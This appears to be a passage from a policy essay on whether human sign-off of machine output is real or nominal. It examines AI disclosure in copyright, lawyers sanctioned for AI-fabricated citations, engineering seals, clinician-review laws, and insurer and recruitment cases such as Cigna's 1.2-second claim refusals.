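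The declaration was also of limited use to readers, because when Amazon introduced the rule, it did not show the declaration on the book's page. The declaration was for Amazon, which could reject or remove books that broke its guidelines.

### What happens when people do not disclose AI use

The Copyright Office examines about half a million applications a year, and it said in a court filing that it relies on the information in the application and any correspondence with the applicant. Applicants must exclude from their claim any AI-generated material that makes up more than a trivial part of the work. They can describe it briefly, without listing their tools or giving proportions. An examiner who receives an ordinary-looking novel has little way of knowing whether a machine wrote it.

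In both of the best-known American cases, the office learned about the AI use from publicity. Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention Midjourney, but the picture had attracted national media attention. Kashtanova registered the whole of *Zarya of the Dawn* in September 2022. The office began cancellation proceedings the next month after seeing social media posts about how Kashtanova had made the comic, and later replaced the registration with a narrower one. Both creators had talked openly about using AI, and someone who kept quiet about it would have been much harder to catch.

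A similar case in India had a less definite outcome. The country's copyright office challenged a registration connected with Ankit Sahni's AI tool, and Sahni replied in December 2021 that the office had no power to cancel the registration. The office had not responded when Managing IP published its *Weekly take* after the *Zarya* decision in 2023.

The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. A year later it put the number of registrations for works created using AI in the thousands. These figures include only cases in which the office knew about the AI. It does not appear to have published figures on undeclared AI material, or on how many registrations it has cancelled or narrowed for this reason. The rate of honest disclosure can't be calculated from the half a million annual applications, because nobody knows how many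 of those works contained enough AI material to require disclosure.

Even an undeserved copyright registration gives its owner some advantage in court. If the owner obtains it within five years of publication, a court will presume that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are true. A defendant then has to produce evidence that a machine wrote the text.

But the owner takes a risk by going to court. A defendant can demand drafts and chat logs. If the owner knowingly misstated something in the application, and the office would have refused registration had it known the truth, the registration can become useless for the lawsuit. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created. That case did not involve AI, but the same rule applies. Knowingly misstating an important fact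 in an application can also lead to a fine of up to $2,500.

Companies with valuable works therefore have a reason to keep evidence of human authorship. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses using AI to write software are documenting their engineers' contributions and keeping people involved in high-value projects. They are also relying more on trade secret protection, which does not require a human author. Most books and articles are never litigated, so a false claim of human authorship may never be tested in court.

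KDP's declarations are even harder to study from outside. Amazon does not appear to have published how many books are declared as AI-generated, what share of declarations it checks, or how many books it has removed for a false answer. Even if a detector correctly identified machine-written text in a book, an outsider could not tell whether the publisher had declared the AI use to Amazon.

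## What does a professional's signature on machine output certify?

A lawyer who signs a brief that a language model wrote is answerable for it in court, whether or not they read it, though signing does not make them its author for copyright purposes. The signature also certifies that the lawyer has taken some care over the brief. If the lawyer signs after only a cursory review, the brief still counts as human work for purposes of liability, but the lawyer has breached the duty of care that came with signing.

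Under the US federal rules, a court must strike an unsigned paper unless the lawyer promptly corrects the omission. But a clerk cannot tell whether the lawyer read a paper before signing it, and the client may not find out either. Clients can generally sue a careless professional only over a loss, and an unread brief that happens to be accurate rarely causes a loss.

### The duty of reasonable inquiry

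Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a US federal trial court certifies that its legal arguments are tenable and its factual claims have support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Until 1993, the rule also stated that the signature certified that the signer had read the paper. The drafting committee deleted this statement as unnecessary because, according to its official note, the remaining duties obviously require a lawyer to read a paper before filing it.

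Good faith is not a sufficient defence. In *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991), Justice O'Connor described the signer's responsibility as "personal, nondelegable" and applied an objective standard. A publisher had planted errors in its own directory and accused a competitor of copying them. The judge's law clerk spent about an hour on the telephone and found that nine of the ten supposed errors were correct entries. The Supreme Court upheld the sanction because the publisher, although it believed its claim, could easily have checked it.

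Courts disagree about whether they can sanction a lawyer for signing a sound filing without checking it. In *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare* (1994), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld sanctions on two lawyers who had copied another lawyer's complaint and relied on his research, regardless of whether the complaint had merit. Two years later, the appeals court for the western states held in *In re Keegan Management* that judges may not sanction a lawyer over a well-founded complaint merely because the lawyer failed to investigate. By that reasoning, judges cannot use Rule 11 to punish a lawyer in California for signing an accurate machine-written complaint without reading it.

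The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) applies lawyers' general ethical duties to generative AI. It calls for an "appropriate degree of independent verification or review", with the degree depending on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not need to read every contract if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. The standard is stricter for court papers, where lawyers must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors before filing.

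The opinion also suggests that good past experience with a tool may justify less checking. The National Law Review published the objection that vendors constantly update their models, so last week's accuracy is a weak guide to today's. The objection is fair, but it applies less to a lawyer who retests the tool after each update. Without retesting, a lawyer could use past experience as an excuse for not checking the output.

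The opinion also advises that lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend reviewing a machine's draft, but not for the hours it saved them. An hourly lawyer can therefore pass the cost of careful review on to the client, while a lawyer on a fixed fee has to absorb it.

Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court documents without considering what the signature means.

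### A reply brief in Texas

In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined the lawyer Heather Hersh $2,500 over a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh was the only lawyer who had signed it. The brief was part of an appeal against sanctions that the trial judge had imposed on a colleague for suing without a minimal investigation.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She admitted using AI only when the judges asked directly, and said that it had only helped to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) did not believe this account. The court had searched the legal databases that Hersh named and could not find the quotations. Hersh also did not describe any steps she had taken to verify the brief's factual claims,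 "so the court concludes that she took none".

This puts the burden of proof on the signer. But the judges asked how Hersh had checked the brief only because they had already found errors in it. A lawyer who hasn't read a brief will probably never be asked if it contains no visible errors.

The same court had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. It dropped the idea after many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. The certificate would probably have added little, since a lawyer who signs briefs unread could sign it unread too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state has changed its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This narrower duty may be more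 useful, because a judge can check the citations in minutes.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun in London

The leading English judgment deals with two cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde had sued a London council, Haringey, for failing to house him while it reviewed a decision on his homelessness claim. His barrister, Sarah Forey, signed legal grounds that cited five non-existent cases and stated that the law "requires" a council to provide such housing, when under the statute it only "may".

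Haringey's lawyer pointed out that he could not find the cases. Forey drafted a dismissive reply and asked the solicitors who had instructed her to review it. Victor Amadigwe, the supervising solicitor, approved the reply on condition that a paralegal changed "I" to "we" and "me" to "we". The paralegal made only those changes. This is a clear example of nominal review, because the solicitor corrected the pronouns but nobody at his law centre looked up the five cases. The law centre had no practice of checking the authorities that barristers cited.

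A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards Haringey's costs. At a later, higher-level hearing, Dame Victoria Sharp (2025) held in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, because she had either knowingly cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. The court chose not to start proceedings, partly because Forey was very junior and there were questions about her supervision, but it referred both her and Amadigwe to their regulators.

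In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from two banking companies. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, filed a witness statement based on legal research that Al-Haroun had done himself with AI and other online tools. The papers before the court contained 45 citations, and 18 of the cases did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers, which helped persuade the court that Hussain had not known about the fakes. The court still referred him and his firm to their regulator.

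Sharp said that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them professionally. She compared this to a lawyer's existing responsibility for a trainee's work. The standard requires a specific action, as the European Commission's fact-checking requirement does for news articles, so a lawyer can't meet it by just looking over the output.

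Responsibility depended on who filed the documents. Another barrister had seen Al-Haroun's material and advised against the application, but did not warn that the cases were fake. The court did not refer him to his regulator, partly because he had not submitted the material to the court.

### Liability without proof that a machine was involved

The English judge who ordered the £2,000 payments could not determine whether Forey had used AI, but he did not need to. She had put her name to cases that did not exist, which was improper however she had found them.

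In March 2026 a federal appeals court imposed one of the heaviest American penalties for fake citations. It fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for briefs with more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, and made them pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs. According to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations.

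An advantage of rules about responsibility is that a judge can hold a signer to account by checking whether the cited case exists, without asking how the text was written. An authority that wants to enforce a labelling duty has to prove that a machine wrote the text, and a copyright claim can depend on who chose the words.

Errors are becoming harder to spot. Elrod notes that they now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, so somebody has to read the decision to catch them. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left in the false account of the cases.

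### Why the number of detected cases cannot give a rate

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, maintains the best-known list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the list had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by then. Charlotin believes the total is not very large, all things considered, and attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

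The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the last figure covers less than eight weeks and may omit recent decisions. The list had 1,455 cases in mid-May and grew by 879 over the next six months. Only about 700 decisions date from that period, assuming the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly. The rest were presumably older cases that Charlotin added late, and the same may happen with this autumn's cases.

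The 2,334 cases on Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, don't show how often lawyers sign unread machine output. The list includes only filings that a court has addressed in a decision, and Charlotin calls the universe of all fake citations "necessarily wider". The list also includes many people who had no lawyer. In February 2026, Elrod counted 239 cases by US lawyers on it, after excluding judges and litigants without lawyers. Calculating a rate would also require the number of briefs lawyers have drafted with AI, for which no reliable figure exists.

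Even a complete list of fake citations would measure errors, not reviews. A lawyer who signs ten unread briefs, one of which contains a fake case, has done ten nominal reviews but appears on the list at most once. If better models produce fewer fake cases, the number of detected filings will fall even if lawyers read no more carefully than before, and it could fall even if they read less.

Scientific papers allow a better estimate, since researchers can collect whole archives and check every reference. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors included 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings is possible in principle but would still miss unread filings whose citations are accurate.

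### Engineers: responsible charge and plan stamping

Engineers have dealt with nominal sign-off for much longer. US states require a licensed engineer's seal on many kinds of building plan, so an unlicensed designer may offer an engineer a fee to seal finished drawings. The profession calls this *plan stamping*, and licensing boards prohibit it. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) bars engineers from signing any plan "not prepared under their direction and control".

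A professional who signs work must have been in *responsible charge* of it, which the US licensing boards' joint model law defines as direct control and personal supervision. This is much more demanding than the tests for automated decisions, which a reviewer can usually satisfy by examining a finished result before it takes effect. An engineer who first sees the plans when they are complete may examine them carefully and still not have been in responsible charge, because someone else made the design decisions.

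Under Florida's rules, the engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions made during the project, in enough detail to "leave little doubt" about their proficiency and involvement. The questions might cover the design criteria, the building codes, the method of analysis or the choice of materials. Engineers have to show that they made the decisions and knew enough to make them, but they do not have to defend those decisions as if they were on trial.

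A board can use such an interview even when the building is sound. Lawyers usually face questions about their checking after someone has found a mistake, whereas an engineer who cannot explain why a beam is a certain size has a problem even if the size is right. But an engineer could study the plans the night before the interview and give good answers about decisions they had no part in.

Florida has a separate procedure for an engineer who wants to adopt plans that another engineer has already sealed. The second engineer does not have to redraw them, but must have "rethought and reworked the entire design process" and must be able to produce records of the calculations, site visits and research on demand. This requirement makes it harder to pretend to have done this work, and it deliberately makes adoption laborious.

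The best-known American disciplinary case followed the collapse of two suspended walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in July 1981, which killed 114 people. In the original design, long rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one. In its drawings, the steel fabricator replaced these with two shorter sets, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This roughly doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The structural engineering firm stamped the drawings as reviewed, but nobody there calculated whether the new connection would hold.

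Jack Gillum had sealed the structural plans, and Daniel Duncan was the project engineer under him. They argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri's licensing board revoked both their licences, and a state appeals court upheld this in 1988 (*Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects*). Missouri law made engineers personally responsible for plans they sealed, so Gillum could delegate the work but remained responsible for it. The plans came from Gillum's own firm, so this was not plan stamping in the usual sense, but the case shows that a board may treat a stamp without a calculation as a serious failure in itself.

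In Case 86-2, the NSPE's ethics board considered a chief engineer who sealed his staff's plans without checking them in detail, because there were too many and he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical. An engineer who seals a program's output because the program has been reliable is making much the same argument.

In Case 24-02, the board applied the principle to AI. A hypothetical engineer uses AI-assisted drafting software to generate design documents, gives them a cursory review and sends them to the client, who finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the use of AI as such. The American Society of Civil Engineers similarly says in a 2024 policy statement that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace the judgement of a licensed engineer.

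These positions do not settle one hard case. Suppose a program generates 500 designs for a footbridge and an engineer chooses one, recalculates the main loads and seals it. The engineer set the requirements and checked the result, but may be unable to explain why the program placed a brace where it did. On a strict reading of responsible charge, the engineer should work that out before sealing the plans, which would use up some of the time the program had saved.

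### Clinicians: review, approve, determine

Several US states have passed laws that reserve a step in health care for a licensed person. These laws use different verbs, and the choice of verb affects what a clinician must do.

Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in August 2025. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, a licensed professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may generate treatment plans or recommendations only with the professional's "review and approval". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

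"Approval" is the easier requirement to meet, since a therapist can give it with one click. "Review" implies that the therapist looks at the plan, but the act doesn't define the word or require the therapist to compare the plan with session notes. A therapist who reads a fluent, plausible plan in 20 seconds and approves it has arguably complied. The wording also allows the therapist to start from the machine's suggestion.

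California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further. It governs health plans and insurers that use software to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

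To *determine* something is to decide it, and an insurer's doctor who only confirms a computed refusal can hardly claim to have decided anything. The list of what the doctor must consider is even more useful, because it ties the decision to particular documents. If the insurer's system shows that the doctor never opened the patient's history, the insurer would struggle to argue that the doctor considered it. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and does not stop the doctor from seeing the software's suggestion first, so it would be difficult to challenge a doctor who skims all three items and agrees with the software.

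The restriction covers refusals, delays and changes, so an insurer may still let software approve requests alone. This is sensible for patients, who rarely object to approvals. But it also means that insurers are most tempted to review nominally when they refuse requests, where human time costs the most. Reports about practices at insurers such as Cigna and UnitedHealth have made this a current concern. State insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, so SB 1120 does not cover many patients.

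Arizona's rule has the most explicit wording. Since July 2026, it has required an insurer's medical director to "individually review" a refusal based on medical necessity and exercise "independent medical judgment", without relying solely on recommendations from any other source.

| Wording | What the clinician must do | Approving a batch unopened | Reading only the machine's output, then agreeing |
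|---|---|---|---|
| "Review and approval" (Illinois, therapy plans) | Look at the plan and accept it | Breach | Arguably enough |
| Determination "made only by" a clinician, "reviewing and considering" listed items (California, insurers) | Decide the case from the provider's recommendation, clinical history and circumstances | Breach | Breach |
| "Individually review" with "independent medical judgment" (Arizona, insurers) | Examine each refusal and reach their own view | Breach | Probably a breach |

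All three laws rule out approving machine output without looking at it, as does the "read and reviewed" exception for patient messages in California's AB 3030. The three laws differ on whether it is enough for a clinician to look only at the output. "Independent" judgement is the strongest of these terms but also the hardest to prove afterwards, as it was under Colorado's first draft standard for automated decisions.

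### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that responsibility for an automated system's failure often falls on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, for which early accounts largely blamed the control-room operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude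 had to take over within moments.

Organisations may hire people to sign off on machine output so that they can be blamed for its errors. Wagner makes a similar argument about border police and rubber-stamping. An insurer could give one doctor several hundred software-generated refusals to sign each day, cite the doctor's licence whenever a patient complained, and leave the software and the workload unchanged.

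Courts can reply that personal liability makes people check. If a lawyer could blame the software, fewer lawyers would open the cases it cites. Sharp gave a version of this argument when she warned that lawyers who neglect to check AI research "risk severe sanction". The argument applies well to the lawyers in these cases, who were not in the position of a pilot with seconds to react. Hersh chose her tools, and nobody appears to have prevented her from looking up the cases in a short reply brief. Hussain could have refused to file his client's research.

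It is less certain whether the threat works. A lawyer on a fixed fee might need four hours, worth $300 each, to check a brief properly. If skipping the check carries a one in 50 chance of a $2,500 fine, the expected fine is $50, while checking costs $1,200. (These odds are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) The fine alone would not persuade that lawyer to check, but professional pride or fear of public embarrassment or of losing a licence might.

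Raising the penalties has been tried. From 1983, Rule 11 required judges to sanction every violation they found. The New York City Bar Association (2023) calls that version unworkable and quotes a specialist's view that it had become "a tool of abuse", as lawyers used it against their opponents. The 1993 revision made sanctions optional and gave lawyers 21 days to withdraw a challenged paper before the other side could file a motion for sanctions. The grace period reduced these disputes, but it also made it safer for lawyers to file papers before checking them.

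Liability has the least effect when the signer does not control the pace of work. A manager at Wells Fargo tried reading each affidavit, but her superiors stopped her. The threat of a larger fine would not have given her more time.

The obvious remedy is to make the organisation share the liability. Rule 11 holds a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. SB 1120 places its duties on the insurer, which sets the workload. In *Ayinde*, the court cleared the paralegal, who had followed instructions, and asked regulators to look into the supervision of Forey's training. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that future hearings may examine what they did to prevent such failures. But in the case that Brinsa describes, the court spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and ordered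 the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

Under responsible charge, an engineer who lacked control over a design may not seal it, so an employer cannot lawfully use that engineer's seal to absorb the blame. The other professions mostly let people sign first and ask afterwards how much control they had.

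## How often is human review only nominal in practice?

In a UK government survey cited in the ICO's draft impact assessment, 84% of businesses using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered all kinds of AI, much of which makes no decisions about people. Researchers also didn't observe the checking, and a director whose staff are instructed to check every output can truthfully answer yes without knowing whether anyone does.

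In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported making automated decisions, though 10% of large firms did. In financial services, companies described 2% of their automated decision-making systems as fully autonomous. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and it infers that true automated decision-making is rare because so many systems keep a human role. This inference depends on organisations describing their systems accurately, and the ICO's own study of recruitment, published the same spring, gives good reason to doubt that they do.

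### Recruitment: human for some candidates, automated for others

Automated recruitment tools analyse written applications or skills tests and give each candidate a "fit" score, using weights that the recruiter has set for qualities such as adaptability. In the ICO's 2026 study of employers that use these tools, hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and manually chose who went on to the next stage. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of that study, reports that the evidence indicated the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions, although most of them considered the tools to be decision support.

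The employers may well have described their procedures accurately, since managers could see the scores and did make the selections. However, the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers also could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on scores when a vacancy attracted many applications.

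In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager starts with the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to make them.

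The tool might rate 40 of 400 applicants green, 80 amber and 280 red. If the manager spends five minutes on each green candidate and two seconds on each red one, the green candidates get over three hours in total and the red ones less than ten minutes. Since Article 22A applies to each decision separately, the same manager can make 40 human decisions and 280 automated ones in an afternoon. Decisions about amber candidates may be of either kind, and those candidates have no way of knowing which.

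This is the selective automation that Binns and Veale described in 2021, and it gives human attention to the people who need it least. Candidates who get an interview have little reason to contest the decision. Rejected candidates do have reason to, but an employer that believes its whole process is human will not have told them they can ask for human intervention.

The ICO says employers can either make sure that someone meaningfully considers every candidate, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. It cites a poll by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

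The study is better evidence than the surveys because the ICO compared what employers claimed with signs of what their managers did. But it covers only employers the ICO engaged with, so "most" may not hold for all UK recruiters. No court has tested the ICO's view of the red candidates. An employer might argue that a glance is enough when a candidate plainly lacks an essential qualification, and that could be true for some of the 280.

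### Cigna: refusals at 1.2 seconds each

The best-documented recent example comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim matches the list, the system can approve it automatically. If it doesn't, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, who signs the refusal.

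According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One of them, a doctor, recalled getting through a batch of 50 in about ten seconds, or about a fifth of a second per claim. These averages are the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it, so they don't mean that a doctor looked at each claim for that long.

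Reviewing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. The table shows how much work slower reviews would have required, assuming a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per claim | Total for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | Less than one |
| 20 seconds | 1,667 hours | About 5 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | About 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | About 78 |

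Three medical directors accounted for more than 260,000 of the refusals, and one of them for 121,000. Spending five minutes on each of those 121,000 claims would have taken that doctor about five years of full-time work. Cigna knew the pace because it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled.

Cigna's figures help explain why it did not hire more doctors. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, having previously paid every claim for it without review. Cigna estimated in an internal presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and then a doctor look at the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing 17,800 claims this way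 would have cost over $3.5 million, more than the refusals would have saved. Refusing claims for tests this cheap therefore made financial sense only if each review cost very little.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, argued that it let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse, and that making doctors review each one by hand would only have added administrative costs. This is a serious argument, because if a plan does not cover a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor who studies the file for five minutes may reach the same answer as the list. But in that case the list determines the outcome and the doctor's signature adds nothing, which is awkward for an insurer in a state whose law requires a doctor to decide what is medically necessary.

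Reading the patient's file can also change the outcome. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test for persistent bone pain, which confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary, in a letter signed by the medical director responsible for the 121,000 refusals. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer who had read the records found it justified, and Cigna paid. Few patients go this far, and Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

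### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company said that PxDx sped up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care because refusals came after treatment.

In Danas and Tishyevich's *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a California lawsuit, Cigna said the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before approving a refusal, and that they could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

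The time spent on each review matters much more than whether PxDx counts as an algorithm, since a simple list can replace a doctor's judgement as well as a sophisticated model can. Comparing a procedure and a diagnosis code with a policy the doctor knows by heart might take ten seconds, and it is arguable whether that would be a substantive review. Nobody could do it in 1.2 seconds, let alone for a batch of 50. Cigna's description of the review is therefore believable only if the leaked figure is badly wrong, and the filing gives no other figure.

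The courts have not decided the question. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that at the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the claim that Cigna had wrongly denied the patients benefits, but let other claims go ahead. Those accuse Cigna of breaching its duties to plan members and of unfair competition. So the refusals may have been correct under the patients' plans even if the doctors never reviewed them. The patients' lawyers rely on a California law that requires licensed clinicians to decide medical necessity, and the state has since tightened that law with SB 1120.

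By August 2026, only two of the named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In that filing, both sides proposed a timetable under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The documents Cigna produced may include the doctors' working logs, but a settlement could keep the logs from the public.

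### UnitedHealth: a prediction that sets the schedule

The dispute over nH Predict is harder to assess. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, and estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with about six million others in a database, according to the industry critic Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

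Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients or their families are suing the company, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care.

UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, deal with patients and facilities and may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether further care is necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. The memorandum states that only these doctors can refuse care, and that they review each case individually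 without relying on nH Predict.

The company says that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. The coordinator is ultimately responsible for the schedule. But an insurer is more likely to end a patient's stay on day 19 if a review is scheduled for that day. Even if a doctor read every file carefully, the prediction would still influence which patients were considered for refusal and when, much as the Home Office's visa tool influenced which applicants officers scrutinised.

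The coordinators may also have been under pressure to follow the prediction. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that, according to internal documents, managers wanted clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. Potter adds that this was a target for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. The target presumably applied to a coordinator's average rather than to each patient, but it would still have left little room to disagree with the tool. If the report is right, the weak point in the review is the coordinators' independence, which the time doctors spent on each file would not reveal.

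Neither of the two widely circulated statistics from this case measures how carefully anyone reviewed the claims. The first is a "90% error rate". The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, and 180 of them would succeed. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also normal in this market: Potter reports that in 2023, across all private insurers that provide Medicare benefits, more than 80% of appeals against refusals succeeded.

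The second statistic comes from a Senate investigation. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites the investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The contractor and its software arrived together that July, so new staff, training and policies could account for part of the increase. A higher refusal rate also does not necessarily mean that doctors read less before refusing.

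The lawsuit against UnitedHealth may produce much better evidence. The patients' main remaining claim is that the company broke a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how it evaluated and paid coordinators, and what savings it expected. It does not have to hand over the source code. Most recently, the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until mid-October to disclose their experts. No court has yet ruled on how the doctors made their decisions.

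### Poland: a 1% override rate and unhappy clerks

Unlike insurers, public bodies sometimes publish how often staff override the machine's output. In 2014, Poland introduced a profiling system for unemployed people in nearly 350 local job centres. Clerks entered 24 pieces of information about each person, some from an interview, and the system assigned the person to one of three profiles. Those in the second profile, about two thirds, could get many kinds of help. The third profile, around 30%, was for people facing serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them very little.

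Clerks could accept or refuse the profiling result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they overrode it in just under one case in 100. Staff did not seem to think this was because the system was nearly always right. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. AlgorithmWatch gives two reasons for the low rate: clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

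Research on the clerks makes the number harder to interpret. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who were critical of the algorithm so seldom corrected it. Working conditions and management were part of the reason, but clerks also worked around the system without openly overruling it. Clerks had to ask people, for example, about their main obstacle to finding work and match the answer to one of 22 options. A clerk who knew which options led to the second profile could pick one of those, and the system would record the result as an accepted recommendation.

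People may therefore have influenced more than 1% of the outcomes even though the override rate was 1%. In some offices the computer effectively decided, and in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. Clerks may have accepted many results without thinking, which would reduce human influence, and quietly manipulated others, which would increase it. The published rate doesn't show how common either was.

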